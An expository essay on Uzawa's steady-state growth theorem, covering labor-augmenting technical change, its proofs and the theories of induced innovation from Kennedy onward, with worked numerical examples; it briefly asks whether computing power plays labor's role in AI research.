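# Uzawa's theorem and technical change that augments the input that cannot be accumulated

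## Constant growth, and what it means for technology to augment an input

In 1961, the Japanese economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved that an economy can grow at a constant rate, with a stable division of income between labor and capital, only if its technical progress has the same effect on output as a growing supply of labor. Jones and Scrimgeour (2004), in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*, recall that economists in the 1960s were already asking why progress should take this one narrow form. Understanding Uzawa's proof and the question it raised requires a simple model of an economy and some vocabulary for technical progress.

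### Output, capital and labor

The model economy makes one good from two inputs. Capital, written $K$, is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment. Labor, $L$, is the number of workers. The production function $F$ gives the economy's output, $Y = F(K, L)$, for any combination of the two.

This function has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both $K$ and $L$ doubles $Y$. A second, identical factory with as many workers makes as much as the first. Doubling only the machines less than doubles output, because the same workers are spread over more machines. An input's marginal product is the output added by one more unit of it. Economists assume that it is always positive but shrinks as that input grows and the other stays fixed.

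A firm in a competitive market hires workers until the last one adds just enough output to cover the wage, and it rents machines by the same rule. The wage $w$ therefore equals the marginal product of labor, and the rental price $R$ equals the marginal product of capital. Daron Acemoglu's MIT lectures, *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024), show that under constant returns these payments add up to total output: $Y = wL + RK$. The capital share is $RK/Y$ and the labor share is $wL/Y$, so the two shares add up to one.

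Capital comes out of output itself. Households consume an amount $C$ and save the rest, the savings turn into new machines, and a fraction $\delta$ of the old machines wears out each year:

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = Y - C - \delta K$$

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year with a capital stock of 300, of which 5 percent wears out annually. Replacing the worn-out machines takes 15 of that output. If households consume 79, 21 is left for investment, so the stock grows by 6, or 2 percent.

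No such equation exists for labor. In the standard model, the workforce grows at a rate that doesn't depend on how much households save. Capital is called an accumulable input because people build up its stock out of output, which they can't do with labor, land or the ore in the ground.

Saving alone cannot keep output per worker growing. Trevor Swan, in *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956), wrote the growth rate of capital as $sY/K$, where $s$ is the fraction of output that people save. If capital depreciates at rate $\delta$, its growth rate is $sY/K - \delta$. As a fixed number of workers get more machines, each additional machine adds less output, so $Y/K$ falls and capital grows more slowly. In Acemoglu's version of the model, with a constant workforce and no technical progress, growth stops once $K/Y$ reaches $s/\delta$. With a saving rate of 20 percent and depreciation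 of 5 percent, growth stops when capital equals four years' output. After that, output per worker can rise only if technology improves or people save more, and higher saving restarts growth only temporarily.

### Kaldor's facts

Real economies have not stopped growing in this way. In 1961, the year of Uzawa's proof, the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor listed the regularities he saw in the long-run growth of capitalist countries, which he called "stylized facts". Output per worker grows at a steady rate, and capital per worker grows too. The ratio of capital to output, the rate of profit on capital, and the shares of wages and profits in income show no long-run trend.

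On a balanced growth path, output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, show how such a path in the one-good model reproduces Kaldor's facts. Some of these facts are linked by definition, since the capital share is the return on capital multiplied by the capital-output ratio. In their figures for the postwar United States, a gross return of 11.1 percent and a capital stock of 2.89 times annual GDP give a capital share of 32 percent, leaving 68 percent for labor.

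Kaldor's article presented no data of its own. It summarized patterns that others had reported for the period before 1950. Herrendorf and colleagues therefore checked his list of facts against American and British data since the Second World War. They found that constant trends describe most of the series reasonably well, with some sizeable exceptions. American GDP per worker grew by 2.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1967 but by only 1.4 percent a year over the next twenty years. Labor's share of American income has fallen since 1990. In Britain the capital-output ratio has risen, mainly because houses have become much more expensive.

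Herrendorf and colleagues still count the Kaldor facts as first-order features of both economies. That seems fair for the ratios but a bit generous for growth, which in Britain fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1947–67 to 0.3 percent in 2007–17, a decade that includes the Great Recession. This does not affect the proof of Uzawa's theorem, which concerns any economy whose growth is balanced. But the less closely actual countries fit the Kaldor facts, the less anyone can infer from the theorem about their technology.

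### Progress that acts like more of an input

Technology enters the model through two multipliers:

$$Y = F(BK,\ AL)$$

A rise in $A$ augments labor, meaning that doubling $A$ has the same effect on output as doubling the number of workers. A rise in $B$ augments capital in the same way. The products $BK$ and $AL$ are effective capital and effective labor.

The word "augment" refers only to the effect on output, so labor-augmenting progress may come from better machines as well as better training. *Harrod on the classification of technological progress* (Besomi, 1999) quotes an example from a 1937 letter by the Oxford economist Roy Harrod, in which a man who used to mind five machines can now mind ten. Output per worker and machines per worker both double, so the number of machines per unit of output is unchanged, and the effect is the same as adding a second man. Harrod also assumed that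 the people who build machines improve at the same pace as the people who use them.

The letter was part of a long argument about which inventions deserve the name "neutral", in the sense that they favor neither capital nor labor. The answer depends on what one holds constant while comparing the economy before and after the invention. Rohánková (2017), in *Modeling Technological Progress and the Steady-State Growth Theorem*, sets out the three standard definitions, which carry the names of John Hicks, Harrod and Robert Solow. In the notation above they come to this:

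| Neutral according to | What grows | Production function | What progress leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks | $A$ and $B$, at the same rate | $A \cdot F(K, L)$ | the ratio of the two marginal products, at a given $K/L$ |
| Harrod | only $A$ | $F(K, AL)$ | the factor shares, at a given $K/Y$ |
| Solow | only $B$ | $F(BK, L)$ | the factor shares, at a given $L/Y$ |

The Hicks row uses constant returns to scale. If both inputs become more effective by the same factor, that factor can be taken outside the function, where it multiplies output.

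Hicks proposed his definition in 1932 because he cared about how income is divided between workers and owners of capital. Harrod, as Besomi reconstructs it, wanted to know which inventions would leave an economy's steady growth undisturbed. In 1948 he defined an invention as neutral if, at a given rate of interest, it does not change the ratio of capital to output. This fits the pattern Kaldor described, in which the return on capital and the capital-output ratio are both constant, so capital's share of income is constant too. Joan Robinson had already seen in 1938 that an invention that is neutral in Harrod's sense has the same effect as an increase in the supply of labor with unchanged technique. So "Harrod-neutral" and "purely labor-augmenting" mean the same thing, and the literature on Uzawa's theorem uses both terms.

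### How easily one input replaces the other

The effect of technical progress on the division of income depends on how easily firms can substitute capital for labor. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the relative price of those inputs changes by one percent. According to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*, Hicks and Robinson introduced it independently in 1932 and 1933. If machines become one percent cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using half a percent more machines per worker, $\sigma$ is 0.5. The two inputs are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

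In most production functions $\sigma$ would vary from point to point. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Solow introduced a function in which it does not, in a 1961 article whose history Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, has traced. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. With the two kinds of technology included, the function is

$$Y = \left[\gamma_K (BK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \gamma_L (AL)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

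where $\gamma_K$ and $\gamma_L$ are fixed weights that add up to one. At $\sigma = 0$ the inputs combine only in fixed proportions, like shovels and diggers, and a spare shovel is worth nothing. As $\sigma$ goes to infinity they become perfect substitutes, and output is just a weighted sum.

Dividing the marginal product of capital by that of labor gives the relative price of the two inputs, a step that Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, an earlier edition of the lectures, carries out for skilled and unskilled workers. Multiplying the result by $K/L$ turns it into the ratio of the two income shares:

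$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labor share}} = \frac{\gamma_K}{\gamma_L}\left(\frac{BK}{AL}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Only the ratio of effective capital to effective labor matters here, along with the sign and size of the exponent.

Suppose the capital share is one third, so that the ratio of the shares is 1 to 2, and let effective capital double relative to effective labor. If $\sigma = 0.5$, the exponent is $(0.5 - 1)/0.5 = -1$. The doubling therefore cuts the ratio in half, to 1 to 4, and capital's share falls from 33 to 20 percent. If $\sigma = 2$, the exponent is $+0.5$. The ratio goes up by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to about 0.71 to 1, and capital's share rises to 41 percent. Repeating the doubling gives the following capital shares:

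| Effective capital relative to effective labor | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting level | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 times | 20% | 33% | 41% |
| 4 times | 11% | 33% | 50% |
| 8 times | 6% | 33% | 59% |

In the left-hand column, the input that became more plentiful earns less because its relative price falls so much. When the inputs are complements, extra machines need workers to run them. Firms compete for the workers, wages rise, and the rental price of a machine relative to the wage falls faster than the number of machines grows. If $K$ itself doubles and $\sigma = 0.5$, that relative price drops to a quarter of its old level, so twice as many machines earn half as much relative to labor. The direction of the effect does not depend on the CES formula. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) gives the standard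 proposition that, for any two inputs under constant returns and cost minimization, the faster-growing input gains income share if $\sigma$ is above 1 and loses it if $\sigma$ is below 1.

Progress that augments an input need not favor that input. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $B$ doubles while the number of machines stays the same, the marginal product of a machine falls by half relative to that of labor, so the owners of machines earn less relative to workers. Acemoglu therefore distinguishes capital-augmenting progress, which acts like more capital, from capital-biased progress, which raises the marginal product of capital relative to that of labor. Capital-augmenting progress is capital-biased when capital and labor are substitutes, but labor-biased when they are complements.

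With the same starting shares, doubling effective capital while effective labor stays fixed raises output by 20 percent if $\sigma = 0.5$ and by 30 percent if $\sigma = 2$. When the inputs are substitutes, as with $\sigma = 2$, further increases in effective capital can raise output without limit. With $\sigma = 0.5$, no increase in effective capital can raise output more than 50 percent above its starting level, because the fixed amount of effective labor limits production.

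The middle column of the table is the special case $\sigma = 1$. There the CES function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function,

$$Y = (BK)^{\alpha}(AL)^{1-\alpha}$$

in which the capital share equals $\alpha$ whatever happens to the inputs. Growth models use it constantly, partly because it delivers one of Kaldor's facts for free. It also erases the distinction between the two kinds of progress. Rohánková shows the algebra: one can fold $B$ into the labor term by defining a new technology level $\tilde{A} = B^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}A$, and then $Y = K^{\alpha}(\tilde{A}L)^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at one third, doubling $B$ raises output by 26 percent, and so does multiplying $A$ by 1.41. Somebody who observed only output, capital and labor could never tell which of the two had happened. All three definitions of neutrality coincide here. Textbooks sometimes attach an exception to Uzawa's theorem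 for the Cobb-Douglas case, but Jones and Scrimgeour point out that it needs none, because in that case any progress already counts as labor-augmenting.

For every other value of $\sigma$ the distinction matters, and the shares can stay constant only if effective capital and effective labor grow at the same rate. In AI research, AI systems now supply a kind of labor that may grow even faster than the computing power the research also needs, so computing power might play the role that human labor plays in Uzawa's theorem. Does the theory then predict that progress in AI research will mainly let researchers do more with the same computing power, and if so, under what conditions?

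## 1961: Uzawa's theorem and its proof

Whether another input could replace labor in Uzawa's theorem depends on which property of labor the proof uses. According to Jones and Scrimgeour, Uzawa's main aim in 1961 was to formalize Joan Robinson's 1938 diagrammatic argument that Harrod-neutral progress is labor-augmenting. The result that now carries his name follows easily from this, but he never stated it as a theorem with its own direct proof.

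In 2004, Jones and Scrimgeour couldn't find a clear version anywhere else either. The closest was in a textbook by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin, who assumed that progress augments capital, labor or both at constant rates. That assumption left a small gap, because a new technology might change the production function in a way that no pair of multipliers $A$ and $B$ can describe.

### The theorem

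The modern theorem closes the gap by letting technology change in any way at all. Write output as

$$Y_t = F(K_t, L_t;\ t)$$

where the last $t$ is the date, since the function itself may differ from one year to the next. At every date it has constant returns to scale. Labor grows at a constant rate $n$, and capital accumulates as before, by $dK/dt = Y - C - \delta K$.

Now suppose that from some date $T$ onward output, capital and consumption each grow at a constant rate, $g_Y$, $g_K$ and $g_C$, and that people always invest some of what they produce. The theorem has two parts:

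1. The three growth rates are equal. Call the common rate $g$.
2. From date $T$ on, $Y_t = F(K_t, A_tL_t;\ T)$, where $A_t$ equals 1 at date $T$ and grows at the rate $g - n$.

In the second part, the date inside the function stays at $T$. An economist could correctly calculate every later year's output from the unchanged technology of the starting year, using the actual capital stock and an inflated number of workers.

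This version is close to the one in *A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem* (Schlicht 2006), which drops earlier versions' assumptions about how people save or whether wages equal marginal products. Groth (2013), in *Balanced growth theorems*, points out that the production function needs only constant returns, not diminishing marginal products.

### Schlicht's proof

Schlicht's paper is five pages long, and the proof takes up about one of them. Jones and Scrimgeour (2008), in *A New Proof of Uzawa's Steady-State Growth Theorem*, adopted this proof in place of the longer argument in their 2004 paper. Schlicht's path begins at date 0. Irmen (2013), in *A Generalized Steady-State Growth Theorem*, lets the path begin at any finite date, and the steps below do the same.

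The first part uses only the accumulation equation. If capital grows at the constant rate $g_K$, dividing that equation by $K_t$ gives

$$g_K + \delta = \frac{Y_t}{K_t} - \frac{C_t}{K_t}$$

The left side never changes, so the right side cannot change either. The first ratio grows at the rate $g_Y - g_K$ and the second at $g_C - g_K$. For their difference to stay constant, the two changes have to cancel at every date:

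$$(g_Y - g_K)\,Y_t = (g_C - g_K)\,C_t$$

If output grows as fast as capital, the left side is zero, so consumption must grow at that rate too. If it does not, neither side is zero, and output and consumption must grow at the same rate for the equation to hold at every date. The two brackets are then equal, which leaves $Y_t = C_t$. This means that nothing is invested, which contradicts the assumption that people invest.

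Schlicht's argument for this last case has a small gap. He says that an economy that consumes all its output has no capital, but it could also have a stock of old machines that nobody replaces and that shrinks at the rate $\delta$. Groth avoids the problem by assuming positive saving from the start.

The second part uses constant returns. At the starting date,

$$Y_T = F(K_T, L_T;\ T)$$

Output and capital have both grown at the rate $g$ since then, and labor has grown at $n$. So each starting quantity equals the later quantity scaled back by its own growth:

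$$Y_t\,e^{-g(t-T)} = F\!\left(K_t\,e^{-g(t-T)},\ L_t\,e^{-n(t-T)};\ T\right)$$

Constant returns make it possible to multiply output and both inputs by $e^{g(t-T)}$. This removes the scaling from output and capital but not entirely from labor, which has grown at a different rate:

$$Y_t = F\!\left(K_t,\ e^{(g-n)(t-T)}L_t;\ T\right)$$

The factor in front of $L_t$ is $A_t$, and the proof is complete.

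An economy starts with output of 100, capital of 300 and 100 workers. Labor grows by 1 percent a year, and output and capital grow by 3 percent. After ten years of continuous compounding, output is 135, capital is 405 and the workforce is 110.5. $A$ has grown by 2 percent a year, from 1 to 1.22, so the 110.5 workers count as 135 of the original ones. Capital, effective labor and output have all increased by the same 35 percent, as constant returns require.

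The multiplier applies to labor because labor need not grow at the same rate as output. If the workforce also grew by 3 percent, $A$ would stay at 1 and there would be no technical progress. Irmen notes that if labor grew faster than output, $A$ would have to fall.

### A second derivation, by growth accounting

The same result follows from splitting output growth into the contributions of its inputs. Russell (2011), in *On Harrod Neutral Technical Change. Uzawa Revisited*, starts this way, and Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, use the version with multipliers on the inputs. Let $Y = F(BK, AL)$, and let $s_K$ be capital's share of income. When firms pay each input its marginal product, one percent more effective capital raises output by $s_K$ percent, and one percent more effective labor raises it by $1 - s_K$ percent. So

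$$g_Y = s_K\,(g_K + g_B) + (1 - s_K)(n + g_A)$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the growth rates of the two technologies. On a balanced path capital grows as fast as output. Setting $g_K = g_Y = g$ and solving for $g_A$ gives

$$g_A = (g - n) - \frac{s_K}{1 - s_K}\,g_B$$

If $B$ is constant, $A$ grows at $g - n$, as in the theorem. If $B$ grows, effective capital grows faster than output, so effective labor has to grow more slowly than output. The ratio of effective capital to effective labor then rises every year, and the income shares change unless $\sigma = 1$.

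In the same economy, with a capital share of one third, $A$ initially grows by 2 percent a year, and effective capital and effective labor both grow by 3 percent. Then $B$ starts to grow by 1 percent a year. If $A$ still grows by 2 percent, output growth rises to $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 3 = 3.33$ percent, and growth is no longer constant. Output growth stays at 3 percent only if the growth of $A$ slows to 1.5 percent a year. Effective capital then grows by 4 percent and effective labor by 2.5 percent.

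In the CES function, capital's share equals $\gamma_K (BK/Y)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$. Since $K/Y$ is constant, $BK/Y$ grows by 1 percent a year. If $A$ keeps adjusting so that output grows by exactly 3 percent, capital's share moves as follows:

| Years since $B$ began to grow | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 25 | 26% | 33% | 38% |
| 50 | 20% | 33% | 43% |
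| 100 | 12% | 33% | 55% |

With $\sigma = 2$, the path cannot last. After about 140 years $A$ would have to start shrinking to keep growth down to 3 percent, and after about 220 years capital alone would produce all the output.

In the column for $\sigma = 0.5$, the path can last forever. Output, capital and consumption all grow by 3 percent a year, and yet $B$ keeps growing too. This does not contradict the theorem, because Schlicht proved that a purely labor-augmenting technology would give the same output along the path, not that the actual technology has that form. Here the actual technology also augments capital, as the falling return on capital shows. Jones and Scrimgeour made constant factor shares a condition of their 2004 theorem, which excludes this case. So for a CES function, we can rule out capital-augmenting progress only if growth and factor shares are both constant and $\sigma$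 differs from 1.

Inventors have no particular reason to slow the growth of $A$ to keep output growing by 3 percent. Suppose instead that $A$ keeps growing by 2 percent, $B$ grows by 1 percent, and households save a fixed fraction of output. If $\sigma = 0.5$, output grows faster for a while, then slows back toward 3 percent as the gain from $B$ nears the 50 percent limit of the earlier example. Capital's share falls toward zero. If $\sigma = 2$, growth speeds up without limit. The economy settles on a new balanced path, with growth of 3.5 percent and the old income shares, only if $\sigma = 1$.

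### The Cobb-Douglas exception

The middle column is the Cobb-Douglas case, where $B$ can grow by 1 percent and $A$ by 1.5 percent forever while output grows by 3 percent and the shares stay constant. The combined technology from Rohánková's algebra, here $\tilde{A} = B^{1/2}A$, then grows by $0.5 + 1.5 = 2$ percent a year, which again equals the growth rate of output minus that of labor. So the theorem holds here but doesn't rule out any mix of the two kinds of progress.

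Most estimates, however, put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1, as Casey and Horii report. They show that capital-augmenting progress can still be part of balanced growth if production uses other inputs, such as land or energy, and capital has an elasticity of exactly 1 with just one of them. Effective capital can then grow faster than output, and the effective amount of that input more slowly, without changing either one's share of income. They describe the evidence on whether energy is such an input as inconclusive.

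### Which input progress must augment

The proof doesn't require capital to be machines or labor to be people. Casey and Horii state the theorem for any number of inputs, and $K$ differs from the others only in that people build it up, unit for unit, out of saved output. Every other input gets its own multiplier, which grows at the rate of output minus that input's own growth rate. If output grows by 3 percent a year, labor by 1 percent and land not at all, technical progress has to augment labor by 2 percent a year and land by 3 percent.

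So the theorem is better stated in terms of each input's role than its name. On a balanced growth path, technical progress must augment whichever input does not grow at the same rate as output, at a rate equal to the difference between the two growth rates.

In a Malthusian economy, population rises and falls with output while the amount of land is fixed, so labor keeps up with output by itself. Li and Huang (2016), in *A variant of Uzawa's steady-state theorem in a Malthusian model*, find that steady growth in such an economy requires purely land-augmenting progress and rules out labor-augmenting progress. Casey and Horii likewise say that labor could count as part of $K$ in this setting.

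Irmen works out the case that Schlicht passed over, in which people consume all their output and replace no machines. The capital stock then shrinks at the rate of depreciation, so $B$ must grow at the rate $g + \delta$ to keep effective capital growing in step with output. With 3 percent growth and 5 percent depreciation, capital-augmenting progress must be 8 percent a year, in addition to the 2 percent for labor.

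Less extreme cases lie in between. Under the standard accumulation equation, a unit of output that people save always becomes one unit of new capital. Falling prices of machines change that, and so do the costs of installing equipment and learning to use it. Li, Huang and Zhou (2014), in *Is Harrod-neutrality Needed for Balanced Growth?*, replace the equation with

$$\frac{dK}{dt} = I^{\beta} - \delta K$$

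where $I$ is the output that people invest and $\beta$ is less than 1, so that each additional unit of investment yields less new capital than the one before. Capital then grows at only $\beta$ times the rate of output. If $\beta = 0.8$ and output grows by 3 percent, capital grows by 2.4 percent, and $B$ has to grow by the missing 0.6 percent.

Li and colleagues conclude that the restriction on technology comes from the accumulation equation, not from the growth model. This seems right, and Casey and Horii's definition of $K$ makes the same assumption explicit. The example is less persuasive. The extra cost depends on the absolute amount of investment, so two identical countries that merged would get less new capital from the same total investment. When Li and colleagues use the more common formula, in which the cost depends on investment relative to the existing capital stock, progress again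 has to be purely labor-augmenting. In any case, the rule by role covers their exception, since capital that grows more slowly than output is another input that needs augmenting.

### Balanced growth is an assumption

The theorem gives a condition that technology must meet if growth is balanced, but it does not imply that growth will be balanced. Technical progress can augment capital while $\sigma$ is below 1, and an economy with such progress will not have both constant growth and constant shares.

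Groth also proves a partial converse. If technology is purely labor-augmenting and $A$ grows at a constant rate, a balanced path exists, provided the production function allows a high enough ratio of output to capital. The economy starts on that path only if households save the right share of their income. In the example economy, investment must add 3 percent to the capital stock of 300 and replace the 5 percent that wears out. That takes 24 units of output a year, so households have to save 24 percent of their income.

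Russell cites calculations, going back to the 1960s, in which an economy that starts outside its steady state takes longer to approach it than the lifetime of anyone alive at the start. He therefore doubts that we can learn much from the theorem about actual economies, which are still on their way to a steady state.

The formula in the second part also holds only along the path. Casey and Horii stress that $F(K_t, A_tL_t;\ T)$ gives the right output for the inputs the economy actually uses, but may be wrong for even slightly different ones. The formula alone therefore can't show what would happen if households suddenly saved more. They also show that if an input's share of income is constant along the path, the formula gives that input's correct marginal product, and that if the elasticity between capital and another input is constant, it gives that elasticity correctly too. In the column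 for $\sigma = 0.5$ above, where the shares drift, the formula matches output every year but gets the return on capital wrong in every year after the first.

The theorem does not depend on who invents things or why, so it holds whether technical progress is free or firms pay for it. Irmen checked the second case by assuming that part of output is spent on research and only the rest is available for consumption and new capital. As long as this remaining output has constant returns in capital and labor, the theorem applies to it unchanged.

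### Does the theorem explain anything?

Many economists have found this unsatisfying, because the theorem establishes which kind of progress balanced growth requires but not why such progress should occur. Schlicht quotes a 1998 textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who see "no good reason that technological change takes that form." Schlicht himself concludes that steady growth is a "highly singular and therefore highly improbable case."

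Jones and Scrimgeour replied in 2008 with an intuition that Groth spells out. Under constant returns, one can divide the production function by output:

$$1 = F\!\left(\frac{K_t}{Y_t},\ \frac{L_t}{Y_t};\ t\right)$$

This is the recipe for one unit of output. As technology improves, the old quantities of capital and labor would make more than one unit, so the recipe must use less of something. Capital consists of saved output and grows at the same rate as output, so $K/Y$ stays constant and the recipe must use less labor. In the example economy, one unit of output takes 3 units of capital and 1 worker at the start, and 3 units of capital and 0.82 workers ten years later. Progress is labor-augmenting when it reduces the labor needed per unit of output and leaves the capital needed unchanged.

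I think this explains why balanced growth and labor-saving recipes go together, but not why growth should be balanced.

Acemoglu and others later tried to fill that gap with models in which firms choose whether to improve the productivity of machines or of workers. In these models, progress becomes purely labor-augmenting in the long run.

Irmen is skeptical of that finding. He examined three such models, one of his own and two of Acemoglu's, and found that in the steady state each reduces to an economy with constant returns and ordinary capital accumulation. Uzawa's theorem then applies, whatever the firms' motives. In the abstract of the version he published in 2018, Irmen calls the labor-augmenting result "mainly an artifact of the underlying mathematical models." This is a fair point about the steady state. But the theorem cannot show that profit-seeking firms would bring an economy to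 that state, or back to it after a disturbance, so a theory of incentives is still needed to explain whether they would.

Schlicht doubts that any such theory can succeed. The early theories, from the 1960s, assume that inventors face a fixed trade-off between saving labor and saving capital. For the theories to work, that trade-off would have to stay the same for decades, if not centuries. He considers this even less likely than labor-augmenting progress that is assumed without explanation. He recalls that around 1970 many theorists, himself included, gave up on growth theory because they did not want to build on such assumptions.

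## 1962 to 1973: The first theories of which input inventors try to save

The fixed trade-off that Schlicht distrusts goes back to Charles Kennedy, an economist at the University of the West Indies. In *Induced Bias in Innovation and the Theory of Distribution* (1964), Kennedy tried to repair Hicks's argument from three decades earlier about why inventors save labor.

### Hicks's claim and Salter's objection

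In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that saves the input that has become relatively more expensive. Acemoglu's *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001) quotes this passage along with Hicks's view that the faster growth of capital than labor in Europe over several centuries had naturally encouraged labor-saving inventions.

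The economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms care about total cost, so a dollar saved on machines is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages, even if wages have just doubled. Higher wages give a firm a reason to use more machines per worker with the methods it already knows, but this ordinary substitution doesn't explain why the firm should prefer one kind of invention to another.

In his answer, Kennedy accepts that firms care only about total cost. If a firm spends 67 dollars on wages and 33 on machines, an invention that cuts its labor needs by 1 percent saves 67 cents, and one that cuts its machine needs by 1 percent saves 33 cents. If the two inventions are equally hard to make, the firm prefers the one that saves labor, because labor is the larger part of its costs.

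This differs slightly from Hicks's claim, because a higher price does not always mean a larger share of cost. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the rental price of machines and $\sigma$ is 0.5, firms spend about 5 percent more on labor relative to capital. If $\sigma$ is 2, they replace so many workers that relative spending on labor falls by 9 percent, and inventors have more reason than before to save capital. So Hicks's claim holds only when the inputs are complements.

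### Kennedy's frontier

Acemoglu sets out the theory in a version close to that of Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps, two economists who extended Kennedy's model in the mid-1960s. Firms choose how fast to improve $A$ and $B$ so as to cut their costs as quickly as possible at the moment. At given quantities of capital and labor, this is the same as maximizing the growth of output:

$$s_K\,g_B + s_L\,g_A$$

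where $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of capital and labor. Firms can't have as much of both kinds of progress as they like. The most labor-augmenting progress they can get depends on how much capital-augmenting progress they choose:

$$g_A = \varphi(g_B)$$

This is the innovation possibilities frontier. It slopes downward, and it gets steeper as $g_B$ rises, so each further gain in $g_B$ costs more $g_A$ than the one before. Substituting the frontier into the firms' objective and setting the derivative with respect to $g_B$ to zero gives $s_K + s_L\,\varphi'(g_B) = 0$, or

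$$-\varphi'(g_B) = \frac{s_K}{s_L}$$

The left side is the amount of labor-augmenting progress that firms give up for one more point of capital-augmenting progress. Firms choose the mix where this equals the ratio of the cost shares. The same condition would apply to inputs other than machines and workers, such as the computing power and researchers in a laboratory's budget.

Take the following frontier, with growth rates in percent per year:

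$$g_A = 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_B - \tfrac{1}{4}\,g_B^2$$

Its slope gives $-\varphi'(g_B) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_B$, so firms choose $g_B = 2\,s_K/s_L - 1$:

| Capital share | $s_K/s_L$ | $g_B$ | $g_A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | −0.33 | 2.14 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.81 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 60% | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

### Why capital-augmenting progress dies out

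The condition by itself doesn't favor labor. With a capital share of 60 percent, firms in the example put all their effort into augmenting capital. Progress becomes purely labor-augmenting when the condition is combined with capital accumulation.

Suppose the economy has settled down, with constant growth and constant shares, and $\sigma$ is not 1. Uzawa's theorem then requires $g_B = 0$, because capital already grows as fast as output, and Irmen shows that his general version of the theorem covers the typical model of the 1960s. What the frontier adds is the income shares. Since $g_B$ is zero, the firms' condition becomes

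$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = -\varphi'(0)$$

In the example, the slope at that point is one half, which makes capital's share one third. Labor-augmenting progress is 2 percent a year, so output grows by 3 percent a year if the workforce grows by 1 percent. Saving doesn't appear in the formula for the shares, so if households save more, the economy ends up with more capital per unit of output but the same division of income.

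The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had reached this conclusion before Kennedy, in a 1962 paper that was not published until 2010. In *A New Technical Progress Function (1962)* (von Weizsäcker 2010), the distribution of income influences whether technical progress saves labor or capital. In the long run progress is Harrod-neutral, and a parameter of the technical progress function determines the income shares of labor and capital.

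Acemoglu's intuition for the result is that an economy can get more out of capital by accumulating it or improving it, but can get more out of a fixed number of workers only by improving their technology. All technical progress therefore augments labor, while capital grows through saving.

Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, considers a case without accumulation, in which both inputs grow at given rates that do not depend on output. If capital grows by 2 percent a year and labor by 1 percent, then with the frontier above, the shares are constant when $2 + g_B = 1 + g_A$, which happens at $g_B = 0.61$ and $g_A = 1.61$. Output grows by 2.61 percent, faster than either input, and capital's share is about 45 percent. Progress is faster for labor, the input that grows more slowly, but it augments both inputs forever. Purely labor-augmenting progress therefore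 requires an input that keeps pace with output by itself, and a difference in the inputs' growth rates is not enough.

### Why the result needs complements

An economy could have a resting point and never reach it. Acemoglu reports that Drandakis and Phelps showed that the economy converges to its resting point if $\sigma$ is below 1.

In the economy with accumulation, if capital's share starts at 40 percent while capital is still three times output, firms choose $g_B = 0.33$ and $g_A = 1.81$. With the capital stock growing by 3 percent and the workforce by 1 percent, effective capital grows by 3.33 percent and effective labor by 2.81 percent.

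If $\sigma$ is 0.5, an input's income share falls as the input becomes more plentiful. As capital's share falls, firms gain less from augmenting capital and move back along the frontier toward augmenting labor. This continues until capital's share is one third and $g_B$ is zero.

If $\sigma$ is 2, the more plentiful input gains share. Capital's share rises above 40 percent, firms put still more effort into capital, and its share rises further. The table follows the example for 90 years, with households saving 24 percent of income and machines wearing out at 5 percent a year:

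| Years | Capital share, $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| 60 | 36% | 40% | 46% |
| 90 | 35% | 40% | 52% |

In the right-hand column, capital's share reaches 60 percent after about 110 years, and labor-augmenting progress stops. If capital's share had started slightly below one third, it would have drifted toward zero instead. In *Unemployment and Innovation*, Stiglitz (2014) finds the same instability for $\sigma$ above 1. The economy reaches the resting point only from a narrow set of starting positions, and a slight deviation eventually drives labor's share to zero or one.

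He also concludes that with $\sigma$ below 1 the economy oscillates as it approaches its resting point. In the left-hand column, however, the share falls steadily. Firms have already chosen the best mix, so small changes in the mix hardly affect output growth. The capital-output ratio therefore barely moves and does not push the shares past their resting point. Closing half the gap to the resting point takes almost 40 years.

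Kennedy's firms look only at today's cost shares, even though the benefits of research come later. Stiglitz points out that ignoring future shares makes no difference at the resting point, where the shares are constant, but can matter elsewhere if $\sigma$ is above 1. If firms expect labor's share to be high, they choose research that makes it high, and likewise if they expect it to be low.

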